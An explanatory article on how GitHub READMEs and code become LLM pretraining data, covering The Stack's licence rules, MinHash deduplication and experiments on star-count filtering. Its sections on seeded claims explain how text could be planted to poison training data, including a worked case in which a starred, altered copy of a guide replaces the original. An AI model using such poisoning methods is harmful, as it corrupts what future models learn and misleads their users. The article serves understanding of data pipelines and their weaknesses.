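# GitHub repositories and star counts as a way into AI training data

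## How text on GitHub becomes training data

GitHub, owned by Microsoft, is a website where programmers store software and work on it together. Each project has its own repository, a folder that holds the code, the documentation and a history of changes. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, copy public repositories in bulk and include them in the data for pretraining. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text one token (often a word or part of a word) at a time. Most of the material from GitHub is code, but a lot of it is ordinary prose, which GitHub does not review before it appears.

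Anyone with a GitHub account can publish on the site. In October 2025 GitHub had more than 180 million users and 630 million projects, and was gaining 230 new repositories a minute, according to heise online's *GitHub* (2025). EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports 34.3 billion commits (saved changes) in the year to September 2026. It also reports that AI agents wrote the first drafts of more than 40% of that September's pull requests (proposals to change a project). These totals generally include private repositories, which outsiders cannot copy.

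### READMEs, stars, forks and licences

The prose is mostly in README files. A README is the introductory text of a repository, usually written in Markdown, a plain-text format with simple marks for headings and links. GitHub's *About the repository README file* describes the README as often the first thing a visitor sees and lists its usual contents: what the project does, why it is useful, how to get started, where to find help and who maintains it. Nothing enforces that list, so a README can hold an essay or a manifesto, and a repository can consist of only a README. GitHub cuts off the display at 500 KiB, about the length of a novel.

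A star is a public bookmark that visitors can give a repository. People use stars to find a project again or to thank its maintainer, and many of GitHub's rankings depend on the star count, as GitHub's *Saving repositories with stars* explains. *What's in a GitHub Star?* (Borges and Tulio Valente, 2018) found that three out of four developers check the count before they use a project or contribute to one. The count therefore works as a popularity score, and since giving a star takes one click, there is also a trade in fake stars from bought or automated accounts.

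A user can also fork a repository, which copies it to their own account. GitHub's terms of service allow this for every public repository. Wider reuse depends on the licence. A permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, lets others reuse the work with few conditions. Choosing a licence is optional, but without one the author keeps all rights under default copyright rules, according to GitHub's *Licensing a repository*. Making a repository private later does not delete the forks and local copies that other people already have.

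### From a README to a training set

*UltraData-Code* (2026) lists the usual steps for turning repositories into a training corpus: language identification, screening by licence and metadata, removal of generated or sensitive content, and near-duplicate removal. Little is known about how the big commercial developers carry out these steps, because they do not publish their training data. The process is clearest in The Stack, an open series of GitHub datasets started by BigCode, a research collaboration run by the companies ServiceNow and Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* documents the newest version.

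Suppose a student writes a small program that renames photographs and puts it on GitHub with a 400-word README. Nobody has starred the repository. What happens to the README?

The student's repository first needs to be on a list of repositories to crawl. For The Stack v3, Hugging Face combined the repository names in GH Archive, a log of public events on GitHub, with those in Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of source code. Uploading code to a public repository is a public event, so the student doesn't need to apply. At this stage, the crawler skipped forks with fewer than five stars, but original repositories needed none, and the dataset's preview shows student exercises with zero stars. By contrast, *daVinci-LLM* (2026), the report on a general-purpose language model, describes a new crawl of GitHub with a minimum of ten stars per repository, which would have excluded the photograph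 program.

In June 2026, GitHub released an index of more than 40 million repositories with signs of non-English natural language, following a commitment to make multilingual data more accessible to open source AI developers (The DropTimes, *GitHub Releases Dataset for Multilingual Developer Content*, 2026). The index helps people find the text but does not contain it.

The crawler then downloaded one snapshot of each repository's main branch, without its history, and finished on 7 August 2025. The dataset therefore still contains a sentence that the student deleted the day after the snapshot, but not one deleted before it. Crawlers also can't download every repository on their lists. For the first version of The Stack, ServiceNow's *BigCode collaboration introduces The Stack* reports 220.92 million repository names, of which 137.36 million (62%) were public and accessible repositories.

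The licence check uses software to scan for licence texts, including in READMEs, because many projects state their licence there. Hugging Face dropped files under restrictive licences and kept those with permissive licences or none, so code from a student who never thought about licensing stays in the dataset.

Duplicate removal cuts far more. Of the 51.76 billion files in that first crawl, only 5.28 billion were unique, about one in ten. Programmers copy each other's files all the time, and without this step a model would train on the same popular file again and again. Exact copies are easy to find. For near-duplicates, the program breaks each file into overlapping runs of five tokens and compares the sets of runs. The measure is the Jaccard similarity,

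J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of runs that two files have in common divided by the number of different runs in both together. The Stack v3 treats two files as near-duplicates from a value of 0.7 upwards.

Comparing every pair among billions of files would take far too long, so the program uses a method called MinHash to give each file a fingerprint of 256 numbers. For each number, it applies a different scrambling function to all the runs in the file and keeps the smallest result. The chance that two files have the same value for any one of these numbers equals their Jaccard similarity, so the share of matching numbers is a good estimate of it. The program then sorts files with partly matching fingerprints into the same buckets and compares only files that share a bucket.

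Uploading copies of a text therefore doesn't multiply it in the training set. Say another user uploads the student's README with one sentence of 15 words added in the middle. Counting words as tokens, the two versions have 392 runs in common out of 415, a similarity of 0.94. They land in one group, and the training set keeps only one file from that group. The same would happen with a hundred such copies. Hugging Face kept the copy from the repository with the most stars.

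The quality filters are crude. They remove files in which fewer than a quarter of the characters are letters, files of more than 100,000 lines, and files with a notice such as "auto-generated" near the top. They also limit line length, except in Markdown files. An ordinary README passes easily, even if its claims are false, because none of these rules tests accuracy. Some developers also grade files with a model so that they can drop the worst, and that model could in principle respond to content.

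Before release, another program replaces the names, e-mail addresses and passwords it detects with placeholders. The files are then regrouped by repository, so that each README is next to the code it describes. The resulting training set contains 173 million repositories and about 4.9 trillion tokens.

A model rarely trains on GitHub alone. The full recipe for StarCoder2, a family of code models, is public. *Name of the Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists 913 billion unique tokens for the largest model, 775 billion of them from repository files. The rest come from discussion threads, notebooks, Wikipedia, scientific papers and similar sources. The proportions differ in general-purpose models, and *daVinci-LLM* describes web text as the backbone of its corpus.

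Many developers use a finished dataset instead of crawling GitHub themselves. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) notes that The Stack v2 and its filtered subsets are commonly used, either directly or as a starting point for further selection. *EngGPT2* (2026), the report on another general model, describes adding part of StarcoderData, a set of about 250 billion tokens derived from the first Stack. That set reflects removal requests only up to February 2023, three years before the report. A README in a popular dataset can therefore end up in the training data of several models, and the old version can still be used long after its author has changed it. Authors can ask to be left out, but BigCode's *Datasets* explains that a removal takes effect in the next version of the dataset, so it doesn't affect models already trained on an old one.

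Last, the model trains on the mix more than once, and each full pass is called an epoch. The largest StarCoder2 model trained on 4.1 trillion tokens in total, or about four and a half epochs, so it processed most sentences in its data four or five times.

### Seeded claims

The student's README might also include the sentence "AI assistants tell their users when they have made a mistake," which has nothing to do with photographs. If the student put it there hoping that future models would learn it, it is a seeded claim, a statement that someone publishes so that models will learn it from their training data.

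Language models learn what AI systems are like partly from what people have written about AI. Someone who wants future models to admit their errors might try to influence them by writing about AI in GitHub READMEs. A company might also use READMEs to get models to recommend its product, or someone might use them to spread a false story. These are all forms of data poisoning, which means adding material to training data to change a model's behaviour. The material can be insecure code as well as text that makes claims.

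A seeded claim can fail in three different places, and success in one says little about the others.

Whether the text gets into training data depends on the path above, the crawl date, the licence, any star threshold, near-duplicates and the filters. Anyone can check this for open datasets, but for closed models it is mostly guesswork.

The student's sentence is about 12 tokens long, which would make it one part in 76 billion of the StarCoder2 mix. Repetition across epochs does not change this proportion, because everything else repeats as well. Developers can change it by cutting one kind of file and keeping all of another. An author can also change it by getting the claim into many files that differ enough to survive duplicate removal.

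A model won't necessarily learn a claim that is in its training data, and "learn" can mean several things. The model might complete the sentence when it sees the first half. It might give the same answer to a question in quite different words, which is better evidence that it has learned the claim and not just the wording. Or it might actually tell its users about its mistakes, which is a separate test because a model can describe a habit without having it. Other training data may also contradict the student's claim, and developers keep training a model after pretraining, with examples of the behaviour they want.

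Stars can affect whether a text enters the training data and, when there are several copies, which version is kept. It is harder to see how they would affect what a model learns from the text. For StarCoder2, Lozhkov and colleagues put the repository's name and file paths before the code half of the time. They did not include star counts, so the model had no direct way to distinguish a famous project from a student's.

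### Training and reading

A model can also read a README without being trained on it. A chatbot with web search may fetch the page to answer a question. A coding agent, a model that edits files and runs commands by itself, may open the repository as part of its work. Some repositories now contain configuration files that set up or direct an agent, as Rojas (2026) describes in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*. Agents drafted those 110 million pull requests in one month, so this kind of reading happens on a large scale.

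When a model opens a GitHub page or file during a task, the text enters its context, the material in front of it for that task, and doesn't change its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The text can have an effect within minutes of publication, but only in sessions where the model opens it. Training on the text takes months or years to have any effect, which is then present wherever the model is used, even if it never opens the repository. Hidden instructions that hijack an agent when it opens a project are a real danger, but they act through the context, whereas GitHub text used as training data acts only through the weights.

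It is easy to confuse text a chatbot found through search with text it learned in training. If a chatbot repeats the student's sentence the day after it went online, it almost certainly found the page through search. To show that a model learned the sentence in training, a tester has to switch off search and file access, use a model trained after the sentence appeared, and ideally compare it with one trained on the same data without the sentence.

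## Filtering by star count: the SantaCoder experiment

The student's photograph program could enter The Stack v3 with no stars. Several older data recipes would have excluded it because they used only files from repositories with many stars. Star counts are a convenient filter because nobody can read millions of repositories, and every repository has a count. *Public Git Archive* (2018), which describes a collection of 182,014 top-starred projects, treats the count as a proxy for both public awareness and quality.

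*The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes an 825 GiB collection of English text for training language models (a GiB is slightly more than a gigabyte). One of its 22 parts comes from GitHub, and for that part Gao and colleagues took only repositories with more than 100 stars. They copied the idea from WebText, an earlier dataset of web pages, whose developers used votes on the discussion site Reddit to judge which links were worth following. Apart from limits on size, stars were the only check on quality, and Gao and colleagues left further filtering to future work.

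Gao and colleagues kept every kind of text file, including READMEs, from repositories with more than 100 stars, so a README could get into The Pile whether or not its claims were true. They used a random 95 GiB of the 631 GiB they had collected, or about 15%, so a README from an eligible repository could still be left out.

Xu, Alon and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code*, trained PolyCoder, a code model with 2.7 billion parameters (weights), on GitHub repositories with at least 50 stars. In October 2021 they downloaded the most popular repositories in 12 programming languages, up to about 25,000 per language. Python and JavaScript reached that limit, so the real threshold for those two was probably higher than 50 stars. They also kept only files in each project's main programming language, which excluded READMEs regardless of star count.

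A star threshold also keeps the number of repositories manageable. *Sampling Projects in GitHub for MSR Studies* (2021) describes a search tool for software researchers that covers only repositories with ten or more stars, mainly for this reason. In a preliminary count, fewer than 5% of Java repositories had that many. The paper acknowledges that stars are not a good proxy for quality or relevance, but defends the threshold as a reasonable compromise. daVinci-LLM's crawl later used the same minimum.

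### The SantaCoder ablation

Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023) tested in *SantaCoder* whether filtering training data by a star threshold makes a model better. They were part of BigCode and needed to decide how to train a new code model, so they ran ablations, experiments that change one part of training, keep the rest the same and compare the results.

Ben Allal and colleagues started with 268 GB of Python, Java and JavaScript files from The Stack. Near-duplicates and personal data had already been removed, and basic filters had been applied to line length and the share of letters and digits. They trained a baseline model with 1.1 billion parameters on all of these files, then trained a second model in the same way, but only on files from repositories with at least five stars. Training each model on 118 billion tokens took 3.1 days on 96 graphics processors.

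Three more models were trained to test other filters. One filter selected files by their proportion of comments, another removed more near-duplicates, and the third dropped files that break into unusually many tokens for their length.

Five stars is a low threshold compared with The Pile's hundred. Ben Allal and colleagues chose it because they thought a smaller number would not indicate popularity, but it still removed 69% of the data. More than 40% of the files came from repositories with no stars, whereas raising the threshold from five to ten would have removed only another 5% of the data. Most of what a star filter removes therefore comes from projects hardly anyone has noticed, like the student's.

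A star threshold also excludes a much larger share of projects than of text. A minimum of ten stars would have kept roughly a quarter of the SantaCoder data, although fewer than 5% of Java repositories have that many. The two figures come from different collections, but the gap is large enough to suggest that popular repositories contain far more text on average than others.

### How the models were scored

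The main tests were HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems. The model gets the name and description of a function and writes the code for it. An answer counts as correct only if the code passes hidden test cases when run. Both sets were originally for Python, and a benchmark called MultiPL-E translates them into other languages, including Java and JavaScript.

The scores have the form pass@k, which estimates the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. Making exactly k attempts would give a noisy result, so Ben Allal and colleagues generated 200 answers per problem. If c of n answers are correct, the standard estimate for one problem is

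pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that a random selection of k answers contains no correct one. The final score is the average over all problems.

Suppose just one of the 200 answers is correct. A random selection of 100 includes it half the time, so pass@100 is 0.5, while pass@1 is only 0.005. With five correct answers, pass@100 is already 0.97. So pass@100 mostly measures how many problems a model can solve at least occasionally, and pass@1 measures how often its first answer works. (The answers for pass@100 also came from a more random setting, which produces more varied attempts.)

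A third test hid one line of a working function and counted how often the model reproduced it exactly. This is the fill-in-the-middle test.

In each table cell, the first number is for the baseline and the second is for the model trained on repositories with five or more stars.

| | Python | Java | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data (GB) | 75.6 → 26.6 | 110 → 35.8 | 82.7 → 20.8 |
| HumanEval, pass@1 | 0.12 → 0.10 | 0.10 → 0.08 | 0.12 → 0.08 |
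| HumanEval, pass@10 | 0.21 → 0.18 | 0.19 → 0.16 | 0.19 → 0.15 |
| HumanEval, pass@100 | 0.36 → 0.31 | 0.35 → 0.30 | 0.33 → 0.30 |
| MBPP, pass@1 | 0.27 → 0.24 | 0.23 → 0.18 | 0.25 → 0.19 |
| MBPP, pass@10 | 0.47 → 0.41 | 0.37 → 0.33 | 0.43 → 0.37 |
| MBPP, pass@100 | 0.67 → 0.63 | 0.54 → 0.49 | 0.64 → 0.59 |
| Fill-in-the-middle | 0.42 → 0.37 | 0.64 → 0.54 | 0.61 → 0.57 |

All 21 scores fell. On HumanEval in Python, pass@100 dropped from 0.36 to 0.31, which is about eight of the 164 problems. The fill-in-the-middle scores fell by 4 to 10 points according to the paper's table, although its text gives 5 to 11%.

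All 21 results compare the same two models, so they are not independent confirmations, and one of the two models might just have turned out badly. The other three filters give a rough idea of how much scores vary. Their pass@100 results ranged from 2 points below the baseline to 4 points above it. The star filter lowered the score by 3 to 5 points every time, a larger drop than with any of the other three. The fill-in-the-middle result for JavaScript is weaker evidence, since stricter near-duplicate removal also lowered that score by 4 points.

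Another worry is that the baseline had copies of the test problems in its training data. People often upload benchmarks to GitHub, and *Dolma* (2024), the paper on a large general dataset from the Allen Institute for AI, reports that more than 90% of HumanEval appears in that dataset. If such copies are mostly in unstarred repositories, a star filter would remove them and lower the scores without making the model worse. Ben Allal and colleagues deleted files containing test samples from both benchmarks before training, which should have removed most copies, though paraphrased solutions could have remained.

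The star-filtered model did better than the baseline in one additional test, despite the paper's conclusion that the star filter hurt on all benchmarks. In this test, the models wrote docstrings, the short descriptions at the start of Python functions. The filtered model scored 18.04 and the baseline 17.67 on BLEU, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how closely the wording matches a human-written description. Ben Allal and colleagues attribute the higher score to the proportion of Python, which was 32% of the filtered data and 28% of the full set.

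The difference is tiny, but this was the only test in which the models wrote prose. The evidence against star filters is limited to code, because the training data had no Markdown files and the experiment didn't test whether popular repositories have better or more accurate READMEs.

### Did the model just have less data?

The star filter removed far more data than the other three, none of which cut more than about a fifth. Perhaps any model would do worse when trained on 83 GB than on 268 GB, regardless of which files the filter removed.

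Both models processed 118 billion tokens. At roughly three characters per token, the baseline went through its files a little more than once, while the star-filtered model had less data and went through its files four or five times. Repeated text teaches a model less than new text does.

Ben Allal and colleagues reply that the two models' HumanEval scores separated early in training, and conclude that the quality of the data must have played a part as well as the amount. This argument is good if the scores separated before the star-filtered model finished its first pass through its data, which by the same rough calculation happened about a fifth to a quarter of the way through training. Neither model had repeated any data until then, so repetition cannot explain a gap that opened before that point.

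The final SantaCoder model's results also suggest that repetition was not the main problem. To train it, Ben Allal and colleagues combined the comment filter with stricter near-duplicate removal, left out the star filter and doubled the training to 236 billion tokens, which meant at least three passes over the data. Its pass@100 on HumanEval in Python was still 0.49, far above the baseline's 0.36, so a model can evidently learn a lot from files it has already processed.

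The filter also changed the mix of languages, but this doesn't explain the drop. Python and Java made up a larger share of the filtered data than of the full data, yet scores in both languages fell.

A better control would have been a third model trained on a random 83 GB. Comparing it with the other two would have shown whether the star-filtered model did worse than the baseline because of the choice of files or because it had less data. The paper reports no such run, so the argument rests mostly on the early gap.

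The choice of tests could matter too. *StarCoder* (2023), BigCode's paper on its next, much larger model, describes HumanEval and MBPP as simple programming puzzles that don't represent the code most programmers write. It also finds that models that do well on them don't always do well on DS-1000, a set of 1,000 more realistic data science problems. Unstarred repositories probably contain many student exercises, which resemble these puzzles. Code from popular projects might better prepare a model for work on large software, but SantaCoder's tests would not have shown this.

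Even so, the results are bad for the star threshold. On the main tests, there is no sign that the selected data made up for any of the lost volume, though the threshold's defenders would expect it to.

### OpenCoder repeats the test

*OpenCoder* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar comparison between two models with 1.5 billion parameters, one trained on the original code data and the other only on files from repositories with five or more stars. The model trained on the original data again did better on the benchmarks. The paper shows this in a graph without exact scores, so the size of the gap is less clear than in SantaCoder. But a different team got this result with different data, so an unlucky training run is a much less likely explanation.

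They also found something that at first seems to favour the star filter: the filtered model had a lower training loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. For a text of N tokens it is

loss = −(1/N) · Σ log p(token | the tokens before it),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and a token with a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.7. Lower is better, as long as the text is the same.

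Each model's loss was measured on its own training data, so the losses were for different text. A collection of very similar files is easy to predict. A model trained repeatedly on a single file would reach a loss near zero and be useless for anything else. Training loss also falls when a model repeats a smaller dataset. The lower loss therefore means that the starred files were easier to predict, but it doesn't show that the model had learned more about programming.

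Huang and colleagues suggest that starred code is better on average but less diverse, and that the loss of diversity outweighs the gain in quality. As evidence, they plot each file as a point, with similar files close together. The star filter visibly changes the distribution of points. They also looked through files, apparently ones the filter had rejected, and found plenty of well-structured code with substantial algorithms.

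This explanation is plausible, but the plot can't establish it. Elsewhere in the paper, Huang and colleagues use the same kind of plot to compare their finished dataset with The Stack v2. They count the tighter clustering of their own data as an advantage, because the outliers in The Stack v2 were often junk, such as files of pure hexadecimal numbers. So a narrower distribution can be good or bad depending on what was removed, and finding out which requires training a model. They also compared the filtered data with the full data rather than with a random sample of equal size, so the question about quantity remains open, as it did after the SantaCoder experiment.

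In both experiments, a threshold of five stars did more harm than good. Both used small code models, and the result might differ for a much larger one. Huang and colleagues still used star counts to decide which of several duplicate files to keep.

### Why Dolma's result doesn't rescue the threshold

*Dolma* seems to suggest the opposite. Its developers compared two sets of filtering rules for the dataset's code by training models with about 1.2 billion parameters. The first set came from RedPajama, an open dataset. *RedPajama* (2024) lists limits on line length, a minimum share of letters and digits, and permitted file types, including Markdown. It lists no star rule. The second set added rules from BigCode's StarCoder. According to the main text of *Dolma*, these remove repositories with few or no stars, files with too few or too many comments, and web pages that are mostly markup.

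Models trained with the larger set of rules had lower perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) on code and did better on general tests.

*Dolma*'s comparison cannot show that the star rule helped, because it changed several rules at once. If the comment rule added 6 points to a score and the star rule took away 4, the score would still rise by 2, and both rules would appear to have helped. SantaCoder's results make this plausible. On HumanEval in Python, its comment filter added 2 points to pass@100 and its star filter took away 5. Rules can also overlap, so that one removes files another would have caught anyway. To isolate the star rule's effect, *Dolma*'s developers would have had to train one model with all the rules and another with all except the star rule.

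The measure also differs. Perplexity on HumanEval shows how well a model predicts the text of the problems and solutions, while SantaCoder's tests check whether the model's own code works. OpenCoder's star-filtered model had the lower training loss but the worse benchmark results, so a model that predicts text better doesn't necessarily write better programs.

It is also doubtful that the bundle contained a star rule. An appendix to *Dolma* lists the filters applied to the code, and the StarCoder rules there concern comments, web pages and XML templates (XML is a format for structured data). Stars are not on the list, and the paper gives no star threshold. The confusion may come from the software that BigCode published for preparing code datasets, whose contents list shows a star filter separately from the additional filters for StarCoder.

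The figures in *StarCoder* also suggest that no star threshold was used. After near-duplicate removal, the remaining filters reduced the Python files from 64.3 GB to 60.4 GB, a loss of 6%. In SantaCoder, a five-star minimum had removed 65% of the Python data.

If the appendix is right, a README didn't need any stars to get into Dolma's code data. The Allen Institute trained its first OLMo models on Dolma, so a permissively licensed README from an unknown student could have been in their training data.

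### StarCoder's star label

StarCoder has 15.5 billion parameters, and its developers trained the base version on one trillion tokens. They used star counts without throwing any files away. In front of some files, they put a label with the repository's star count, so that the model could learn how code from popular projects differs from code that nobody has starred.

They sorted repositories into five groups by star count: 0, 1–10, 10–100, 100–1,000 and more than 1,000. They did not use the exact number because the model might have given too much weight to insignificant differences, such as that between 3,417 and 3,418 stars. The group for zero is further evidence that the data included unstarred repositories.

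Each file had a 20% chance of getting the star label and separate 20% chances of getting the repository name and the file name, so about half of the files had none of the three. The labels were left out so often because a programmer who wants help with a half-finished function normally doesn't supply a star count, and the model has to work without one.

A model trained to predict the next token after a label learns what usually follows it. If files from popular repositories tend to have tidier code, the model can learn to predict tidier code after the label for more than 1,000 stars. In principle, a user can then put that label before a request to get code in the style of popular projects. The model still learns from the unstarred files, which a threshold would have removed.

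Markdown files made up almost a tenth of StarCoder's training data, so the star label may have appeared before many READMEs too. Stars could therefore have influenced what a model learned from a text, as well as whether the text was included in the training data. A repository with a thousand fake stars would have carried the label of a popular project, and the model would have learned from it what popular projects look like. This influence was limited because four out of five files had no star label, and most requests to the model would not include one either.

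The training format of StarCoder2, released a year later, no longer includes the label.

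## The Stack: licence rules and the use of stars to choose among copies

The Stack's developers first check a file's licence, under rules that have become much looser since 2022. If the file exists in many slightly different copies, they then keep only one, using stars to help choose it. No version of the dataset has a general star threshold.

### From permissive licences to no licence at all

For the first version of *The Stack*, Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022) accepted only files with permissive licences. Their software found no licence in about 82% of the 137 million repositories they had downloaded, so most repositories were excluded. The licence rule reduced the files in the 30 programming languages they covered from 29.6 TB to 3.1 TB. The student's photograph program would also have been excluded, unless the student had added a permissive licence.

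Limiting the training data to permissively licensed code lowered performance. Kocetkov and colleagues trained 350-million-parameter models on the Python files, after removing near-duplicates. The model trained on files under any licence or none had a pass@100 of 44% on HumanEval, against 37% for the model trained only on permissive files. The permissive model still matched a similarly sized version of Codex, OpenAI's early code model, which scored 36%.

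In the first release, Kocetkov and colleagues also mistakenly counted three licences (MPL, LGPL and EPL) as permissive, although these require people who change the code to share their changes under the same terms. BigCode removed the files under these licences in version 1.1 and extended the list of accepted licences from 18 to 193.

For version 2, in 2024, Lozhkov and colleagues also kept files for which they found no licence. Hugging Face did the same for version 3, released in July 2026.

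*Fresh Data for Coding Models*, an article on the release of version 3, warns that the public has no right to reuse a file without a licence. Whether training a model requires that right is disputed. Kocetkov and colleagues write that some people regard a model as a derivative work of its training data, bound by the licences, while others expect exceptions such as fair use in US law to cover training.

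According to The Turing Way, an online handbook on research practice, BigCode began with open-source licences because developers who choose one often want others to reuse their code widely. That justification doesn't apply to the new rule, because a student who never chose a licence hasn't expressed that wish.

### How the software assigns a licence

GH Archive, the log of public events on GitHub, records a licence only if the owner set one through GitHub's website. Lozhkov and colleagues found no such record for 96.93% of the repositories in version 2. Some of these may still have had a licence, since an owner can put a licence file in the project instead. The figure also depends heavily on how the developers matched the log to their repositories. Kocetkov and colleagues found a record for 19% of repositories in version 1, compared with about 3% in version 2.

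For all other repositories, Lozhkov and colleagues worked out the licence file by file. They searched for files with names that suggest a licence, such as LICENSE or MIT.txt, and included READMEs and contribution guidelines. A program called ScanCode then compared the contents with known licence texts and returned a standard name for each match. They applied each result to every file in the same folder and its subfolders.

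Hugging Face used this method for version 3 too. A licence file at the top of a repository covers everything in it, and one in a subfolder covers only that subfolder. If several licences cover the same file, the software combines them. It labels the file permissive if at least one licence is permissive and none conflicts with it.

If the student's README ends with "Released under the MIT License", the whole photograph project counts as permissive. If the student has also copied someone's library into a subfolder, along with its more restrictive licence, The Stack excludes only that subfolder and keeps the README. If the README names no licence and there is no licence file, The Stack still keeps the README and labels it "no licence".

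The method could wrongly exclude a project whose README quotes another project's restrictive licence. It can also miss restricted text that an author has copied into a project without its licence. In version 1, Kocetkov and colleagues kept a file if any repository containing it was permissive. They did this to avoid losing permissive files that someone had copied into a restricted project, but they acknowledged that it also let in restricted files copied into permissive projects.

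### Whom the licence rule keeps out

The rule now excludes only files under licences the developers consider too restrictive. Some of these licences forbid commercial use. Others are copyleft licences, such as the GPL, which let people reuse and change a work if they publish the result under the same terms. Kocetkov and colleagues left out copyleft code because the copyleft community had objected strongly to training models on it. Lozhkov and colleagues were unsure what that community wanted and added that there wasn't much copyleft code anyway. In the first crawl, no single version of the GPL covered more than about 0.4% of repositories.

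So the rule protects authors who restrict their work, but it hardly hinders someone who wants to seed a claim, since they can choose a permissive licence or do nothing. Even under the strict 2022 rule, adding a standard licence file would have been enough.

In version 3, a permissive licence still gives a small advantage over no licence, because it can break a tie between two copies of a file.

### What changed between the versions

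Version 3 draws on a crawl of 224 million repositories, and its full corpus lists 43.9 billion files. It holds only a name and a few details for 28.3 billion of these, because the files were binary, larger than 5 MB or of an unrecognised type. The training set covers 173 million of the repositories. The other 51 million had no files left after the later steps.

The five-star minimum for forks applies only to copies made with GitHub's fork function. If a user downloads a project and uploads it as a new repository, GitHub doesn't record the copy as a fork, so it needs no stars.

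| | Version 1 (2022) | Version 2 (2024) | Version 3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences accepted | Permissive | Permissive or none found | Permissive or none found |
| Full size | 6.4 TB | 67.5 TB | 113.7 TB |
| Size without near-duplicates | 2.9 TB | 32.1 TB | 99.3 TB |
| Similarity threshold | 0.85, later 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Copy preferred | No star rule stated | More stars and forks | Most stars, then most forks |
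| If still tied | Not stated | Latest commit | Permissive licence, then oldest repository |

The sizes come from Hugging Face's comparison. For version 1, they refer to the later releases, which covered more than 300 languages. Removing near-duplicates cut the volume by more than half in the first two versions but by only 13% in version 3.

Part of the reason is a bug that made version 2 discard more files than intended, which the team discovered while building version 3, according to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*. Hugging Face also added a check to prevent false matches. The choice between copies therefore affects a smaller share of the text than it used to, though 14 TB is still a lot to discard.

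### How files end up in the same group

The developers have good reason to remove near-duplicates. In experiments by Kocetkov and colleagues, removing them from permissively licensed Python files raised the trained models' pass@100 on HumanEval from 27% to 37%, even though the data shrank from 191 GB to 80 GB. In SantaCoder, a star filter also removed more than half of the data, but scores fell. A model evidently loses little when the missing files are close copies of files it still has.

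Developers also want to keep models from reciting their training data. Mou (2023), in *Large-scale Near-deduplication Behind BigCode*, notes that a model is more likely to reproduce a text word for word if the data contains many copies of it. Mou also reports that removing duplicates more aggressively improved BigCode's models further. BigCode lowered its threshold from 0.85 to 0.7 and switched from comparing single words to comparing runs of five. Longer runs prevent false matches between files that have the same vocabulary but say different things.

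Grouping files is harder than comparing two of them, because the first can be similar to the second, and the second to the third, without the first being similar to the third. For example, a text might have 1,000 different five-word runs. A second author replaces 150 of them, and a third author replaces another 150 of the original runs in the second version. Each new version has a similarity of 850/1,150, or 0.74, to the one before it, but the first and third share only 700 of 1,300 runs, a similarity of 0.54.

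BigCode's software links similar files and puts all files connected by a chain of links into one group, so all three versions would end up in the same group. Mou explains that the team first checked the individual similarities within each group, but got the best models by treating the whole group as duplicates.

It is less clear what happens to such chains in version 3. In one place, Hugging Face describes checking each pair and then grouping the pairs that passed, which would still allow chains. In another, it describes doing the check after the grouping, which might break the chains up.

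Near-duplicate removal can also discard claims seeded in standard texts. Programming tools often create a README for each new project, so many repositories contain nearly the same file. If an author adds one sentence to such a README, the software will probably group the file with the others and drop it, unless the author's repository has the most stars in the group.

In version 2, the software compared only files in the same language, so a README in Markdown and a copy in plain text could both stay in the dataset. In version 3, it compares files across all languages.

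### When the altered copy wins

Suppose a teacher publishes a guide to backing up photographs. The guide is 1,004 words long, so it has 1,000 runs of five words. Its repository has three stars. A year later, another user copies the guide into a new repository and replaces a 96-word passage with a recommendation for a particular company's storage service. This changes 100 runs, because runs that are only partly inside the passage change too.

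The two versions still have 900 runs in common. Together they have 1,100 different runs: the 900 shared ones, 100 found only in the original and 100 found only in the altered copy. Their similarity is

J = 900 / 1,100 ≈ 0.82,

well above 0.7. The software estimates this value from 256 numbers, with a typical error of about 0.02, so it is very unlikely to miss the match by misjudging the similarity.

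The guide and its altered copy therefore belong in one group, and only the one with more stars goes into the training set. If the altered copy has four stars and the original three, the original is left out, and the training set contains no second version that would contradict the recommendation.

The change can be larger still. If x of the 1,000 runs are replaced, the similarity is

J = (1,000 − x) / (1,000 + x),

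which stays at or above 0.7 up to x = 176. That allows a new passage of 172 words, about a sixth of the guide. Changes to single words use up the allowance faster, since each isolated change affects five runs, but 35 of them would still fit. Thirty-five words are enough to reverse a lot of advice.

This is an inference from the published rules. There seems to be no documented case of an altered text replacing its original in The Stack because its repository had more stars. Researchers could look for one, because the full version 3 corpus keeps every near-duplicate with its group number and its repository's stars and creation date. They could count how often the selected file comes from a newer repository than the other files in its group, then read a sample to see what had changed.

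The rule usually favours a well-known original, since a guide with 20,000 stars will outrank nearly any copy. But if the original has few stars, a copy with a handful more, whether given sincerely or bought, will be chosen instead. A great many texts are probably in this position, judging by the share of unstarred files in SantaCoder's data.

When neither repository has stars or forks, The Stack chooses between them by licence. If the teacher never added a licence and the copier chose MIT, it favours the copy. If the licences are also equal, it favours the older repository. Version 2 protected originals even less, because it broke ties in favour of the latest commit, which will often belong to the copy.

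The most-starred copy also has to pass the remaining filters. In version 2 these ran after near-duplicate removal, according to a reply to Yarina on the dataset's discussion page, and Hugging Face lists the steps in the same order for version 3. If the most-starred copy contains a notice such as "auto-generated" near the top, the quality filter should therefore remove it after the other copies have already gone, leaving no copy of the text in the dataset.

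### Why developers prefer the starred copy

Lozhkov and colleagues favoured copies from repositories with more stars "to preserve repository context". They trained StarCoder2 on whole repositories so that the model could learn how the files in a project fit together. If a thousand projects had copied a library of ten files, keeping a random copy of each file would probably leave the ten files in ten different projects. Ranking the copies by stars keeps all ten in the same repository.

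A random choice would also be easier to manipulate. Someone who uploaded a hundred altered copies of the teacher's guide would have a 100 in 101 chance of having one of them chosen. The star rule selects the copy with the most stars, however many copies there are.

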